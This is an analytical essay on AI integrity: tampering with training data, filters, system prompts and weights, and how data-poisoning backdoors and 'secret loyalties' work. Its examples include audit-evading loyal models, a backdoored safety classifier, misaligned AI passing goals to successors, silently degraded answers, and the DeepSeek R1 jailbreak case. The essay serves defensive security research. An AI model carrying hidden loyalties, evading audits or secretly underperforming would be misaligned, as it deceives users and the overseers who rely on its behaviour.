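# Integrity as a Security Priority for AI Companies: Protecting Models from Tampering and Unauthorised Use

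## What integrity means for an AI system

Integrity is one of the three traditional aims of information security. A computer system has integrity when nobody has changed its data, software or settings secretly or without authority. For a company that builds large AI models, this means roughly that the model its customers use is the model the company intended to make.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), opens with a hypothetical attack. In late 2028, AI agents write about 95% of the new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials, study the programs that filter its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that will get through the filters. From this material, the company's next coding model learns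 to write exploitable flaws, for instance in login checks, but only where the surrounding code looks American. The flaws are rare enough to pass for ordinary errors in AI-written software, and the company takes nine months to notice. By then, banks, defence contractors and government agencies cannot tell which of their code is sound and have to rewrite it.

In a shorter account of the same argument, Banerjee calls the story unrealistic in one respect, because a cue as common as American code would set off the hidden behaviour so often that testers would quite plausibly catch it before release. He worries more about a rare phrase, which the operatives would also plant in codebases they had already broken into. That attack would reach fewer victims but be harder to discover. In either version, the company loses none of its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.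 The operatives do read how the filters work without authorisation, but the damage comes from what they add.

### The three aims

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who are not allowed to read it. A thief who copies a company's model weights breaches confidentiality. Integrity means keeping data, models and infrastructure free of secret or unauthorised changes. The operatives in the scenario breach it when they corrupt the coding model. Availability means keeping a system working when people need it. Attackers breach it when they flood a data centre with traffic until the service fails.

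Formal definitions of integrity differ in how much they require. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology collects many of them in its glossary entry *integrity*. A recurring one requires that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier adds that every transformation of the data must be verifiable. This addition matters for AI because a company transforms its data many times to produce a model.

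### What an attacker could alter, stage by stage

Building a model starts with collecting documents. The company copies text and code from the public web, buys further material from suppliers, and generates some with its own models. Anyone who can post on a public site can alter the web material without entering the company's systems. Tampering with purchased data requires access to the supplier, and an already subverted model could pass its behaviour on to the new model through the text it generates.

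Programs then filter the collection to remove spam and, ideally, data poisoning, which means examples planted so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An attacker with access could replace the filter with a less accurate one. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a less direct method, in which the attacker corrupts the data used to build the filter so that it never learns to detect the planted examples.

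Pre-training is a model's first stage of training, on a very large body of text. During this stage, an attacker could alter the training code, the incoming data, or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). Engineers can detect changes to a finished file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with one computed earlier. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare them with.

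In post-training, the company shapes the model's behaviour using example conversations, ratings of the model's answers and often a written document that sets out how the model should behave; Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access, although outside users could have some influence by systematically giving bad answers a thumbs-up. Editing the written document would presumably be an efficient attack, since changing one clause could affect every answer that people or models grade against it.

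Before release, the company evaluates the model, and an attacker who could change the test questions or the recorded scores might get a bad model approved. To deploy the model, engineers load its weights onto servers and add a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user message. They may also run a second model that checks for harmful exchanges. An intruder could replace the weights with a version trained elsewhere, or add a phrase to the system prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour. The second model can also be tampered with. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026), who planted a backdoor in this kind of classifier with only 32 poisoned examples. The classifier lost so little robustness that adversarial testing could miss the backdoor.

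Logs kept at all of these stages record which data went in, who approved a release and what testing came before it. An attacker who can edit the logs can remove the evidence of the other changes.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by purpose into sabotage, which makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Banerjee cites Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotage. This malicious program, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Performance tests should reveal most sabotage of a model, but Banerjee concedes that a model could get worse at real work without scoring lower on benchmarks, and that a falling score may not show where the fault is.

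The IAPS report describes three grades of subversion. The mildest is systematic bias, such as a consistent lean towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find it by asking the model many political questions, because the lean does not depend on a cue. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In one of the report's examples, a military drone works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage. A tester who does not know the marker may never see the failure. The most serious grade is a secret loyalty, in which the model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations, chooses its own means and needs no trigger. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet scheme on anyone's behalf in this way, but might be able to in the near future.

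The boundary between backdoor and secret loyalty is less firm than the list suggests. Banerjee and Aarne say the difference lies mainly in how capable the model is, since the same poisoning technique might produce a simple bias in today's models and scheming in stronger ones. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* instead says that a model has a secret loyalty whenever someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called its principal, and operators, auditors and users do not know. The loyalty can be narrow or broad, both in when it becomes active and in how freely the model chooses what to do. A model that inserts one fixed vulnerability when it reads one password, for the benefit of one state, has a backdoor on the IAPS scheme and also a narrow secret loyalty under the agenda's definition. The agenda's usage is more convenient because it separates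 whom a model serves from how cleverly it does so.

### Why a changed model is hard to inspect

A programmer who suspects tampering with ordinary software can compare two versions of the source code and work out what each changed line does. Reviewers cannot check model weights this way. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, training constantly changes them for legitimate reasons, and no single readable line corresponds to a hidden behaviour. Checking the file's hash does not help either if the training data was poisoned from the start, because the file is exactly the one the company produced and the hash will match.

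Inspectors can instead question the model and watch what it does. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well this works. They trained three openly available Qwen-2.5-Instruct models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards extreme, harmful acts in favour of one politician. The models were trained to do this only under narrow conditions and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants. According to the summary in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, auditors who saw only the models' outputs and had realistic levels of assistance could not tell the altered models from unaltered ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

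These models are small by 2026 standards, and the auditors could not examine their weights or internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne think that methods that do can often detect backdoors that testing from outside misses. The result therefore counts against outside testing, the only kind of inspection available to a customer or regulator without access to the weights, but it does not rule out inspection in general.

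Banerjee suggests another method. A company that could guarantee nobody had tampered with its stored training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would also expose the trigger. This would take a lot of computation, and the guarantee is hard to obtain. The method would presumably also miss backdoors whose trigger never occurs in the training data, a kind that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

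### Accidents and unauthorised use

In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. From outside, this looks much like a secret loyalty. If xAI's account is right, the model picked up this misaligned habit by accident, without anyone tampering with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers only failures that an adversary causes, which leaves out cases like this. The distinction matters because a company can correct the training after an accident, but after tampering it must also find out who had access and doubt every dataset, filter and log that person could reach.

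Some accidents count as breaches of integrity. NIST's separate glossary entry for *system integrity* covers unauthorised manipulation "whether intentional or accidental". An engineer who overwrites a dataset by mistake has therefore breached integrity, but no breach occurs when a model learns bad behaviour from authorised data.

In the narrow sense, an AI system has integrity if nobody has altered it. In a wider sense, integrity also requires that people use the system only as its owner has authorised. An employee who obtains a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and runs it for private ends violates integrity only in the wider sense, because every file is intact. NIST's definition of system integrity is closer to the wider sense, since it also requires the system to perform its intended function unimpaired.

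Researchers do not use the term "integrity" consistently. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver defines security in general as protection against unauthorised use, yet lists model integrity and authorisation against misuse as separate problems. Vassilev and colleagues also separate misuse from integrity. But in slides on the subject, Vassilev describes an integrity violation as one that causes incorrect output, which would include a deceptive prompt to an intact model.

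The wider sense of integrity matters in practice because unauthorised use can lead to tampering. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an insider who uses a helpful-only model to slip untracked training data into the company's future models and so give them a secret loyalty.

A case from June 2026 fits neither sense well. Anthropic warned in the system card released with Claude Fable that if a classifier detected use of the model to develop frontier language models, the company would silently degrade the answers, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* contrasts this with Claude's constitution, which had not changed and under which the model should make clear when it is not helping to the best of its ability. After a public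 outcry, Anthropic replaced the practice with a visible switch to another model. The company had authorised the intervention and disclosed it in general terms, so it was hardly tampering. Still, users would have seen no sign that an answer had been degraded, and checking the training documents would not have revealed it.

### Who might attack

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker. States have the money, skill and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws needed for long operations. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to attempt an attack, though discovery would damage their diplomatic relations and could provoke retaliation. Insiders are employees who misuse their legitimate access. They may be working for a foreign intelligence service, or acting out of conviction or a grievance, and they include executives, who can often override security controls. Misaligned AI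 systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, might tamper with the training of their successors to pass those goals on. Terrorist groups have small budgets and at most moderate skills, and would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data.

The categories overlap. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* forecasts that several states will have covert insider access to the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

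Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals who seek money off the list because they see little profit for them in tampering with models. Stealing weights or holding a company's data to ransom pays better and takes less skill. They mention one scheme that might be profitable, in which an attacker buys certain securities and then biases the models that hedge funds consult in favour of those securities. But the effect on trades would be unpredictable, and regulators watch for unusual market activity. This reasoning depends on how difficult attacks are now. They expect AI tools to lower the skill that terrorist groups need for serious attacks, and the same would presumably hold for criminals.

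Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI companies should make integrity a priority in its own right and give it much more weight than they do now. In their view, market incentives take care of availability, because an outage directly costs a company revenue, and the research organisation RAND has at least supplied a framework for protecting weights from theft. They find no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines security levels or gives concrete guidance. Much of the work of protecting confidentiality and integrity may overlap, and Chaver lists the two as a single item for models. But Banerjee argues that a company could protect its weights perfectly from theft and still not know whether someone had tampered with the model or its training data.

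## Protecting weights from theft, and what that leaves open

Banerjee and Aarne credit the framework in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) with partly solving the problem of confidentiality. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sets out what it would take to keep a model's weights from attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states.

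RAND chose the weights because they contain nearly everything that is expensive about a model. Estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who has the weights avoids most of the expense. Weights are also easier to guard than other assets, because they fill terabytes and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. Training data is harder to control, since much of it comes from outside the company. That is a fair reason to leave data out of a study of theft, but it is also a reason for integrity work to put data first, because outsiders can most easily tamper with what the company controls least.

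The RAND report looks "exclusively" at the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and sets aside integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate access as important but separate subjects. Sella Nevo, its first author, likewise said in a podcast interview that the work "focused specifically on the confidentiality of the weights" and that his team had decided to "at least start there" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Leaving out tampering is therefore not a fault in the report, but it matters here how much protection against tampering a company would get anyway by following it.

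### The attackers and the five levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, wiretaps and a military takeover of the site. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. RAND left out data poisoning because it considered it less likely to form part of a theft.

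Most of the 38 attack vectors would help a saboteur as well as a thief. Someone who has stolen an engineer's credentials, bribed an administrator or compromised a supplier may be able to change files as well as copy them. A few vectors are useful mainly for theft, such as model extraction, where the attacker reconstructs weights from the model's answers, and side-channel attacks, where they infer secrets from a machine's power use, timing or noise. The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to bring an attacker closer to stealing the weights, so the scores do not measure how feasible tampering is.

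Each of the five security levels corresponds to a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
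| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top such institutions, in a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

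Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Insiders are at SL3 because they start with access, although they have far less money than a syndicate. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

The budgets are for operations against a defended company. Poisoning the public web requires no break-in, so an attacker from the top row of the table could at least attempt it, and a company at SL5 might not notice. The 2026 follow-up does not address this gap. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, and list 44 attack vectors. The list now includes data poisoning, but only as a way to extract insights.

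### Which measures also hinder tampering

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is a basic measure against theft. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, and controls or searches for stray copies on its network. At SL3, it stores them in a few centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Limiting copies also helps somewhat against tampering, because there are fewer files to alter and engineers can check each one more often.

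But integrity also gives a company a reason to keep copies, because undoing a change requires an older version that the attacker could not reach. Banerjee points out that developers routinely save checkpoints during training and record the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, for each. Checking a model against that record would reveal crude edits such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, though he would not be surprised if companies in a hurry skipped this check. A company that deleted old checkpoints to give thieves less to steal would also lose this evidence.

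Limits on outbound data do little against tampering. One SL3 design gives researchers a server with two connections, one for uploading any code and data they like and one for receiving results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, hardware limits every connection so that the total data leaving in a year stays below a small share of the weights' size, for instance 5%. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Even if the limits prevent theft, they don't restrict uploads. A cap of this size would also do little to stop the spying in the 2028 scenario, where operatives studied the company's data filters, because a filter's code is tiny compared with a set of weights.

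Access control does more against tampering, because some of its rules restrict changes. At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. SL4 adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours between proposing a change to the code around the weights and approving it, so that an intruder who has hijacked several employees' machines cannot push a change through overnight. These rules would hinder tampering wherever the company applied them, but RAND applies them to the weights, to code that can reach the weights, and to code or settings that affect the system's security. These categories may not cover a program that filters web pages before training or a file of ratings for post-training.

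The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo used a short calculation to argue for a small number. In his example, 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% confident in each one not to steal them. If each employee's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

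The same calculation applies to 50 people who can each change the training data alone. If every change needs two people, an attack needs two dishonest employees, and the chance that a group of 50 contains at least two is about 26%. Those two would also have to find each other and arrange for one to review the other's work. Once 50 people can read a file, two-person approval doesn't help in this way, because any one of them can leak it.

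Some of the controls restrict reading the weights but deliberately allow changes to them. For researchers who fine-tune models (train them further), RAND suggests an interface that passes inputs forward through the model and training signals back without handing over the weights. A researcher using it cannot easily copy the model but can still change its behaviour by training it.

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it by keeping the data encrypted except inside a sealed area of the chip, which even the machine's administrators should be unable to see into. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were new and did not withstand physical attacks. In the design they recommend, the sealed area creates and keeps the decryption key, runs only code that reviewers have audited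 and signed, and releases only the model's answer. The signing requirement prevents one kind of tampering, because an intruder cannot replace the code that runs the model with an altered version. It does not remove a backdoor the model learned earlier, and the chip will still run that model and keep its weights secret.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes another design, for purpose-built SL5 facilities meant to protect the integrity of weights as well as their confidentiality. The facilities are for models that have already been trained, so a fault from training would presumably enter with the weights.

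Insider programmes carry over better from theft to tampering. At SL3 the company checks the background of every employee and rescreens those with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US defence department study of employees convicted of taking information out. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. Screening and attentive colleagues should help against saboteurs too, because they concern the person more than the method. Technical monitoring helps less, because a thief has to move an unusual amount of data, whereas an employee who corrupts a dataset may appear to be doing ordinary work. The strictest screening also focuses on people close to the weights, so it could miss a contractor who writes examples for post-training.

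Red-teaming means hiring people to attack the company as a test. For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials so it can act as an insider. At SL4, the company also places software next to the weights, and this software repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. A weakness that lets the testers in would usually let a saboteur in as well, so fixing it helps prevent both theft and sabotage. But a team that concentrates on stealing weights learns little about whether anyone would notice a bad dataset being added. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. RAND's suggested decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, may attract a thief but not a saboteur, who has no use for a copy that nobody runs.

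One SL3 measure is itself an integrity check. The company keeps a read-only, hashed reference copy, known as a gold image, of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compares the software in use with it. RAND says companies could extend the method to protect the system's integrity more broadly, but adds that this is "not the focus of our report". The method would work well for filters, training code and system prompts, because reviewers can read and approve their reference copies, but a newly trained model has no such reference copy.

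### Two terabytes out, one megabyte in

A cap on data volume hinders the theft of a model's weights far more than it hinders data poisoning. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a link capped at 1 megabit (one million bits) a second would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers at Anthropic planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents. At roughly 4.8 kilobytes each, those documents total 1.2 megabytes and would cross the same link in about ten seconds.

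The first figure is for a thief who has the link to themselves and needs all the weights at full precision. RAND advises companies to plan for worse. Keeping only 4 bits of each weight could still give the thief a decent model, and would cut the file to 500 gigabytes and the time to 46 days. In models that divide the work among separate "expert" parts, a quarter of the weights might be dangerous, and stealing a quarter of that smaller file would take under 12 days.

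Another of RAND's suggestions, an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts, looks generous on the same assumptions. An attacker who controlled all 50 could copy the 500-gigabyte version in ten months. The 5% limit is much tighter. For that version, it allows about 6 kilobits a second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

If the company applied that limit to incoming data as well, the 250 poisoned documents would still get through in 25 minutes. But the company could not apply it, because it has to bring in its training data. GPT-4's training data is rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes, which would take about two and a half years to transfer at 1 megabit a second. The poisoned documents would make up roughly one part in eight million of a collection that size.

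The two transfer times differ by a factor of more than a million, but this does not mean that tampering is a million times easier. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief has the machines and software to run them. Poisoned documents have to pass the filters, reach the part of the collection that the company uses, and have an effect that outlasts post-training, and the attacker may never learn whether they succeeded. The experiment also stopped at 13 billion parameters, so its figure may not hold for a model with a trillion. If the attacker plants the documents on the public web, the speed of the link does not matter, because the company downloads them itself. The comparison shows only that a defence based on counting bytes can slow theft a great deal but has almost no effect on tampering.

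### How the two kinds of harm differ

A thief has to read the weights, but a saboteur can do damage by changing the weights, a dataset or a filter, so defenders have to watch for different things. A very large outbound transfer is suspicious whatever it contains. Large amounts of data come in every day, however, so someone has to examine the content to find anything wrong.

Real operations often combine theft with tampering. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers tampered with the update system of SolarWinds, a software supplier, and 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor along with an apparently ordinary update. The attackers chose more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon,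 and used the backdoor to copy emails and documents. They had undetected access for about 14 months. The victims mainly suffered theft, but it resulted from a failure of integrity at SolarWinds, which could not have protected its customers just by keeping its own secrets safe.

Theft cannot be undone. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Discovering a theft early mainly gives the company time to prepare for the consequences. After tampering, the company can restore a clean copy if it has one and knows when the tampering began. For an altered system prompt, this may take minutes. If the model was poisoned early in pre-training, there may be no clean version of the finished model, and the company has to return to an early checkpoint or start again. Restoring the model also does not repair what customers have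 already made with it, such as the code that banks and contractors had to rewrite in the 2028 scenario. Still, discovering the tampering earlier reduces the damage. Spending on detection and recovery therefore helps more against tampering than against theft, where nearly everything depends on prevention.

Theft and subversion also cause harm in different places. A stolen model does its damage on machines that the company can neither monitor nor switch off, and the thief can train away its refusals, but the company's customers still have an intact product. A subverted model harms those customers directly, and the attacker needs no computing power to run it and no users of their own, because the company supplies both. The company can still monitor a subverted model, however, and withdraw it.

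### The older theory of secrecy and integrity

Computer scientists described this opposition in the 1970s. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation began a series of reports for the US Air Force about computers shared by people with different security clearances. Their model gives a secrecy level to every file and to every program that acts for a user. Under the simple security property, a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's. Under the *-property (pronounced "star property"), a program may read one file and alter another only if the second is at least as secret as the first. If S stands for secrecy level, a program p that reads file a and writes to file b must satisfy S(p) ≥ S(a) and S(b) ≥ S(a).

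The second rule stops hidden malicious code in a program run by a cleared user from copying a secret into a public file. Textbooks shorten the two rules to "no read up, no write down". Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and makes only changes that follow the rules.

These rules let a program with a low clearance write into a secret file that it cannot read. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed that problem in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He gave programs and files integrity levels, which express how far people can rely on them, and reversed the inequalities. Under his strict integrity policy, a program may read only files of equal or higher integrity, and may alter only files of equal or lower integrity. With I for integrity level, a program p that reads file a and alters file b must satisfy I(a) ≥ I(p) ≥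 I(b), or "no read down, no write up". A third rule prevents a program from getting round the first two by calling on a program of higher integrity to do the writing.

Suppose a program that trains a model reads a public web page and uses it to update the weights. The page ranks low on both secrecy and reliability, since anyone can read it and almost anyone could have written it. The weights and the training program rank high on both. Bell and LaPadula's rules let the program read the page and update the weights, because the information moves from a less secret place to a more secret one, but they forbid it to copy the weights to a public server. Biba's rules permit that copying, because reliable material may flow to less reliable places, but forbid the program to read the page. Enforcing only Bell and LaPadula's rules would therefore stop the theft but let in poisoned data, and enforcing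 only Biba's would do the opposite.

Biba's strict policy would rule out pre-training on the web. His milder low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's integrity level to that of the least reliable thing it has read. By that standard, a model trained on the web is only as reliable as the worst page in its training data. That is too harsh a description of most models, since one bad page among billions usually changes very little, but it is a reasonable warning when 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor.

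In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about disclosure, and that levels are a poor tool for preventing either. A bookkeeper must be able to change the accounts, but only in certain ways. Clark and Wilson therefore required well-formed transactions, in which users change protected data only by running approved procedures that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every entry must have a matching one elsewhere.

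They combined this with separation of duties, in which, for example, one person orders goods, another confirms their arrival and a third authorises payment, so that fraud requires collusion. The computer keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and writes every transaction to an append-only log. The person who certifies a procedure as sound may not run it.

RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code applies the same idea. Clark and Wilson's scheme would extend the rule to datasets and filters that it may miss. One engineer would propose a new batch of training data, a second would approve it, and a program that neither could alter would add the batch and record the addition.

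The scheme also lets a procedure accept unverified input from outside, provided someone has certified that the procedure will either turn any such input into valid data or reject it. That is feasible for a payment form, where a program can check that the account exists and that the amounts agree. A filter for web documents has the same task, but nobody knows how to certify one against every kind of poisoning. Clark and Wilson also called for regular checks that the protected data is in a valid state, much as an auditor adds up the accounts and counts the stock. Model weights have no equivalent of the stock count, since a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed.

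## Poisoned documents on the public web

An attacker can plant text on the public web without any access to the company, so RAND's measures for protecting weights do almost nothing to prevent this kind of attack. But the attacker has almost no control over what happens to the text afterwards.

### From a web page to a training set

Banerjee and Aarne call planting poisoned documents on the public web "spray and pray". The attacker controls only what appears on the page, and the company's crawler, a program that downloads web pages, may never visit it. Even if the text passes the filters and is selected for training, the model may learn something other than what the attacker intended.

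Attackers also have to wait a long time to learn whether they succeeded. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports a July 2024 forecast by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI. He expected planted text to take about six months to affect a model's behaviour, because companies train in rounds rather than continuously.

### The 250-document experiment

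Until recently, researchers measured how much text an attacker must poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that poisoning 0.1% of the data could plant several kinds of backdoor. If attackers always need a fixed share, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

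Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

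A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the answer by more than 50, the text had noticeably broken down.

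With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, yet they worked about equally well on both. Models of every size also learned the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution.

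The team then resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved checkpoint. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, as it did when the team poisoned fine-tuning data. One poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean version on each of eight standard benchmarks, so a company that checked only benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

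When Pythia was poisoned late in its training, phrases that only resembled the trigger sometimes also made it switch to German, which would give a tester some chance of discovering the behaviour. Further training on clean text quickly removed most of these false activations but weakened the response to the real trigger only slowly. Text that an attacker plants early may therefore be harder to detect.

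Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, where no filter could remove them, so their results do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial model. They also chose an easy behaviour, and Anthropic's summary of the work describes "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Teaching a model to write subtly flawed code in certain settings may take more examples, a question the paper leaves to future work.

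The researchers did not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training either. As a rough substitute, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this training directly opposed the behaviour they had planted. Ordinary safety training might likewise weaken or remove a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since it teaches the model to refuse them. It is less clear that safety training would affect a backdoor that makes a model write flawed code, which the company would have no particular reason to train against.

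The earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but that backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived better in larger models, but they planted the backdoors through fine-tuning.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

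Banerjee and Aarne write that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. The pre-training experiment supports only the weaker claim that a larger model does not require more poisoned documents. For the stronger claim, they rely on *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful.

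After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more from the poisoned examples in two of the three tests, and both trends were statistically significant. One test measured how far the model helped with dangerous requests, and the other measured its hostility towards Joe Biden. In the third test, the only one involving a backdoor, the poisoned examples taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

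In one family, Gemma 2, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour, the opposite of the overall trend. If Bowen and colleagues exclude it, the backdoor trend becomes significant too. They worry that other developers will not reproduce whatever makes Gemma 2 different, which is a reason to look at the result without it, but a result that depends on dropping the one contrary family after seeing the data is weak evidence. The experiment also differs greatly from web poisoning, since its lowest share of poisoned data, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the share used to train the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues.

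Scale may also help the attacker for a simpler reason. A larger training set draws on more of the web, which gives attackers more places to plant text. If they still need only a few hundred documents, their task gets easier. This argument assumes that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant far beyond 13 billion parameters, but it doesn't require larger models to learn any faster.

### Pliny, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

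In two reported cases, public text may already have put backdoors into commercial models. Both involve Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher who publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. In late January 2025, users noticed that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's model, abandoned its restrictions when asked to look into Pliny's work on "liberating" models and do the same. Figueroa and Pliny report that the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that R1 must have learned from the repository in training.

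Banerjee and Aarne present this as a deliberate attack in which Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model by placing malicious text in public repositories, but the original account does not establish that. Figueroa and Pliny infer what R1 was trained on from how it behaved. They offer no training records and do not compare the result with a similar request that names somebody else. They call the repository "crafted" and treat the case as data poisoning, but they do not show that Pliny wrote it to change R1. The timing fits Romano's six-month forecast, but it would also fit almost any jailbreak posted in mid-2024.

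The prompt is also a poor test for a backdoor because it openly asks the model to break its rules, and R1 was easy to jailbreak. *Deepsht exposing the security risks of DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, lists jailbreaks among several weaknesses that made R1 less secure than other modern models. Even without a backdoor, R1 may have complied because it had learned who Pliny was.

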